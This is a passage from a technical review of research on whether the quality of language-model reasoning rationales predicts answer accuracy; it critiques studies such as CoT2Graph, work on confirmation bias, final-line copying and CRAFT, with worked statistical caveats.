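An accuracy of 70.5% would be poor if 75% of the answers were wrong, since always guessing "wrong" would do better. Banfi and colleagues do not report how often each model was right, but their figures give a minimum share for the more common outcome. Macro F1 averages the classifier's F1 score for right answers and its F1 score for wrong ones. For MiMo, an accuracy of 64.8% and a macro F1 of 51.5% together mean that the classifier correctly predicted one outcome in about 59% of all cases and the other in about 6%, so the more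 common outcome must make up at least 59% of cases. This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over 11 random splits and may not come from identical runs.

CoT2Graph therefore beat a constant guess by at most about 12, 12 and 6 points, and possibly by much less. The result for MiMo is especially weak, because guessing each outcome at random, in proportion to how often it occurs, would give a macro F1 of about 50%.

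The advantage over length alone is more convincing than the smaller advantage over LCoT2Tree because it appears for all three models. The experiments that removed information show that the results are noisy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, hiding only the inference labels lowered accuracy to 63.0%, but hiding all the link types lowered it only to 66.1%, even though this removed more information. Adding a numerical representation of the text also lowered accuracy, to 64.8%, perhaps because there were too few rationales to learn from.

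A classifier trained on MiMo's rationales had a macro F1 of 60.7% on those of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, but one trained on the distilled model's rationales scored only 50.0% on MiMo's. Banfi and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning produces richer structures that include those of distilled models. However, the classifier trained on MiMo's rationales scored only 51.5% on MiMo's own, so MiMo's rationales may just be harder to classify.

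### Planning, merging and redundancy

To find out which steps the classifier relied on, Banfi and colleagues searched for the smallest set of steps that preserved each prediction. When the classifier correctly predicted that an answer was right, the important steps were mostly in the first 20–25% of the rationale. Many of these set out a plan, such as "find the cost of the tickets, then subtract it from $50". When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, the important steps were more often in the middle and more often merged many earlier lines of reasoning.

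Banfi and colleagues note that this pattern explains the classifier's behavior but does not show that merging causes errors. Length could produce the same pattern, because wrong rationales are typically longer and later steps have more earlier steps to link to. A hard question may also require the model to combine more facts.

A similar network classified individual steps. It identified 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, but only 7.9% of false steps and 7.0% of partly false ones. This fits what a graph can represent, since repeating 3 × 8 = 24 creates a repetition link, but changing 24 to 25 can leave every link the same.

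Structure may contain more information about false steps than these figures suggest. A classifier that rarely predicts "false" will recognise few false steps, even if it rates them as more likely to be false than true steps. Banfi and colleagues also found that false steps came before something they depended on about 7% more often than correct steps did, which suggests that structure contains some information about which steps are false.

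Their estimate of wasted steps is less reliable. They attribute 6.6% of steps to repetition for exploration or checking, and 49.0% to "path inefficiency", meaning removable steps or a poor order. But their algorithm visits every remaining step exactly once, so a better order can't shorten the path. The 49.0% therefore depends on which steps GPT-5 Mini labelled redundant or irrelevant. In the longest third of the 7-billion-parameter model's rationales, the two categories add up to 98.9%, and it is hard to believe that only about one step in 90 is necessary for graduate-level science.

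### Choosing among several rationales

A classifier that is often wrong can still help choose among sampled rationales. Banfi and colleagues sampled five rationales per question from the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro and chose the one that CoT2Graph rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy from 43.2% for an average sample to 54.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 68.3%, so CoT2Graph closed about 45% of the gap. Choosing with a model that scores whole responses gave 50.8%, and choosing with one that scores individual steps gave 47.1%. Combining CoT2Graph with the generating model's uncertainty about its tokens gave 56.1%.

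This is better evidence for structure than the GPQA results, because all five rationales answer the same question, so question difficulty can't explain why one looks better than another. But the comparison leaves out majority voting, which needs no classifier and often improves accuracy. CoT2Graph's scores were also moderately correlated with a ranking by length, so part of the gain may come from favouring rationales of a certain length.

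*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also compares rationales for the same question. Across ten models, shorter rationales and those with less review of earlier steps were more often right. The share of steps belonging to failed attempts predicted correctness more strongly and consistently than either measure. Cause and effect are uncertain here too, since failed attempts may mislead the model, or a model already on the wrong track may make more of them.

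### When an initial preference shapes both

A model's initial preference for an answer could produce an association between rationale quality and accuracy within a single benchmark. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated this preference from the probabilities a model gave each option before writing a rationale. They measured its strength by the entropy of these probabilities, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). With four options, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give a scaled entropy of 0.42.

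They looked most closely at Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When its initial preference was strong, it wrote shorter rationales that stated a conclusion more explicitly and gave fewer reasons against the other options. These rationales were also more likely to support the option it already preferred.

The effect on accuracy can be misleading, as these invented figures for 100 questions show:

| Initial preference | Short rationales | Right answers | Long rationales | Right answers |
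|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Weak | 10 | 5 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| All | 50 | 41 (82%) | 50 | 29 (58%) |

Answers with short rationales appear to be 24 points more accurate than those with long ones, but length makes no difference once the strength of the preference is held fixed. A classifier could use length to predict accuracy, but shortening the long rationales would not make the answers more accurate.

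Wan and colleagues also tested whether the preference affects the answer in ways that bypass the rationale. They gave one model a rationale written by another, using only cases where the rationale contained enough information to answer but supported a different option from the one the reader initially preferred. The table shows how often the reader followed the rationale:

| Dataset | Writer | Reader | Strong preference | Medium | Weak |
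|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The reader's preference could not have shaped a rationale that another model wrote, so it must have influenced the answer directly. It is less clear whether this is a harmful bias, because the table does not show which model was right, and a model with good reason to be confident should sometimes reject another model's argument. Strong and weak preferences also occur on different questions, so differences between the questions could explain some of the trend.

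In another test, the researchers supplied the facts needed to answer StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. If the bias arises when a model recalls facts selectively, rationales should help more when the facts are provided. The gain from writing a rationale rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, but it fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B.

### Right reasoning with a wrong final line

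An experimenter can avoid these confounders by changing the rationale directly. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia gave models finished GSM8K rationales and varied the reasoning and the final line, "The answer is X", independently. There were 300 problems in each condition for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer:

| Reasoning | Final line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
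|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 98.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

When the final line was right, accuracy was close to 100% even if the reasoning was wrong. Right reasoning made up for a wrong final line much less often. Garcia concludes that the final line matters far more than the reasoning, and estimates that reasoning affects accuracy by one to five points. But that estimate comes from the conditions with a right final line, where accuracy had little room to rise. When the final line was wrong, right reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one.

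The final line can distort tests that insert mistakes into a finished rationale. Suppose the ticket rationale ends with "The answer is $26". If a researcher changes the 24 in the first step, the model may still answer $26 because it can copy the last line. Changing the last line to $27 may change the answer to $27. The researcher might conclude that the model reasons mainly at the end of the rationale, when the test has only shown where the answer is written.

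Garcia corrupted one third of each rationale at a time. For Qwen2.5-3B, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the other thirds had almost no effect. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test avoids the problem of corrupting the answer line, because the model writes that line itself.

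The wrong answer's position also affected accuracy. When it appeared in a header before the question, Qwen2.5-7B still answered correctly 94% of the time. When it appeared at the end of the rationale, accuracy was 41%, and a more strongly worded ending on a different version of the problems reduced accuracy to zero. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which answered correctly 94% of the time despite a wrong final line, so the results for small models may not apply to current large ones.

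These experiments test how a model reads a finished rationale. To study how it writes one, Garcia applied an early-answering test to Qwen2.5-3B's own rationales. Accuracy was 1.5% with no steps, 2% after one, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete rationales. The model therefore needed to write its steps to find many of the answers, even though it could ignore those steps and copy the final line once the rationale was finished.

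A model that needs to write before answering may not need to write valid steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on rationales swapped between unrelated problems never wrote a valid rationale, yet they solved 82% of problems like those in their training. The models may have done useful reasoning internally, and the study does not test whether their answers depended on the rationales they wrote.

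### Does improving the rationale improve the answer?

Knowing the right answer could also lead a model to write a better rationale. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tests this by giving four models the right answer and asking them to justify it. Automatic quality scores barely changed, falling by 0.003 to 0.010 on GSM8K and rising by 0.004 to 0.009 on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. The rise was mostly an artefact, because the scoring compared each step with the correct option, which the models had copied.

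The same models also tried to find errors in other solutions on PRMBench. Knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the effect in the other was negligible. The researchers conclude that flaws come from the structure of reasoning and not from uncertainty about the answer. The results don't establish this, because PRMBench tests whether a model can detect flaws, which is a different skill from writing without them, and the other scores may be too crude to register an improvement.

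The paper's own method, CRAFT, tries to improve the rationale directly. It samples five rationales, removes steps with unusual terms, and combines the rest into a graph, keeping the links that several rationales support. The model then writes a new rationale by following the graph one step at a time. These are the accuracy figures for GPT-5.4-nano on two sets of logic problems and two sets of competition mathematics:

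| Dataset | One ordinary rationale (%) | Vote over ten (%) | CRAFT with five (%) | CRAFT with one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | 77.0 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 78.4 |
| ProofWriter | 84.6 | 87.0 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 33.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the full method scored slightly differently. CRAFT clearly raises accuracy, but on three of the four datasets, most of the gain remained when it started from a single rationale. With only one rationale, CRAFT can't use agreement between samples to separate good steps from bad ones, so the gain may come largely from having the model work through the problem again in small steps. The full method calls the model about 18 times per problem, and on ProofWriter it adds an extra pass designed for that kind of task.

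Deleting text from a rationale is a cleaner test because it adds no new reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that removing failed attempts from rationales substantially improved accuracy. This is evidence that failed attempts cause some errors by misleading later reasoning. The evidence applies only to this fault, and improving a rationale's wording, for instance, might not have the same effect.

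Nor does improving accuracy necessarily improve the rationale, since the MARIO study found that training for accuracy did not naturally do so.

### Why studies reach different results

A rationale's quality includes properties that affect the answer in different ways. Repeating a check that 3 × 8 = 24 makes a rationale more redundant but does not make its answer less likely to be correct, while a wrong multiplication usually does. Most of the errors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, however, did not affect the argument supporting the answer. A score that counts every error equally will therefore predict accuracy less well than one based only on the steps the answer depends on.

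A rationale's predictive value also depends on the task. *CoRA* (2026) tests whether surface features of the wording can predict right answers. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no predictive value. Many AUROC values on MedQA and OpenBookQA were between 0.50 and 0.60, and prediction worked better on MathQA. A medical rationale can be fluent and well organised but rest on a false fact, whereas confusion in a calculation may be easier to see in the text. AUROC also varied with the training method. For Qwen2.5 on MathQA, it was 0.592 after GRPO and 0.741 after CoRA's own method.

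Problem difficulty affects whether an error in the rationale reaches the answer. The errors that Jia and Mu inserted carried through far more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K, even among late errors with three or four steps left. A model that can easily correct an error will often answer correctly despite it. The connection between rationale quality and accuracy can also weaken on problems beyond a model's training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the gap between right answers and valid rationales widened as problems became harder than those in the training data.

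A classifier's usefulness also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, its accuracy is 70%, compared with 50% for a constant guess, and 70% of the answers it flags as wrong are wrong. If 95% of answers are right, its accuracy is still 70%, but always guessing "right" scores 95%. Out of 100 answers, the classifier flags on average 3.5 of the five wrong ones and 28.5 of the 95 right ones, so only about 11% of the answers it flags are wrong.

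Five of the models in *EngTrace* are close to this situation. They lost only 231 points over 11,250 responses, about 2%, and differed mostly in their derivations. With so few wrong answers, there is little variation in accuracy for even a good measure of the derivation to predict.
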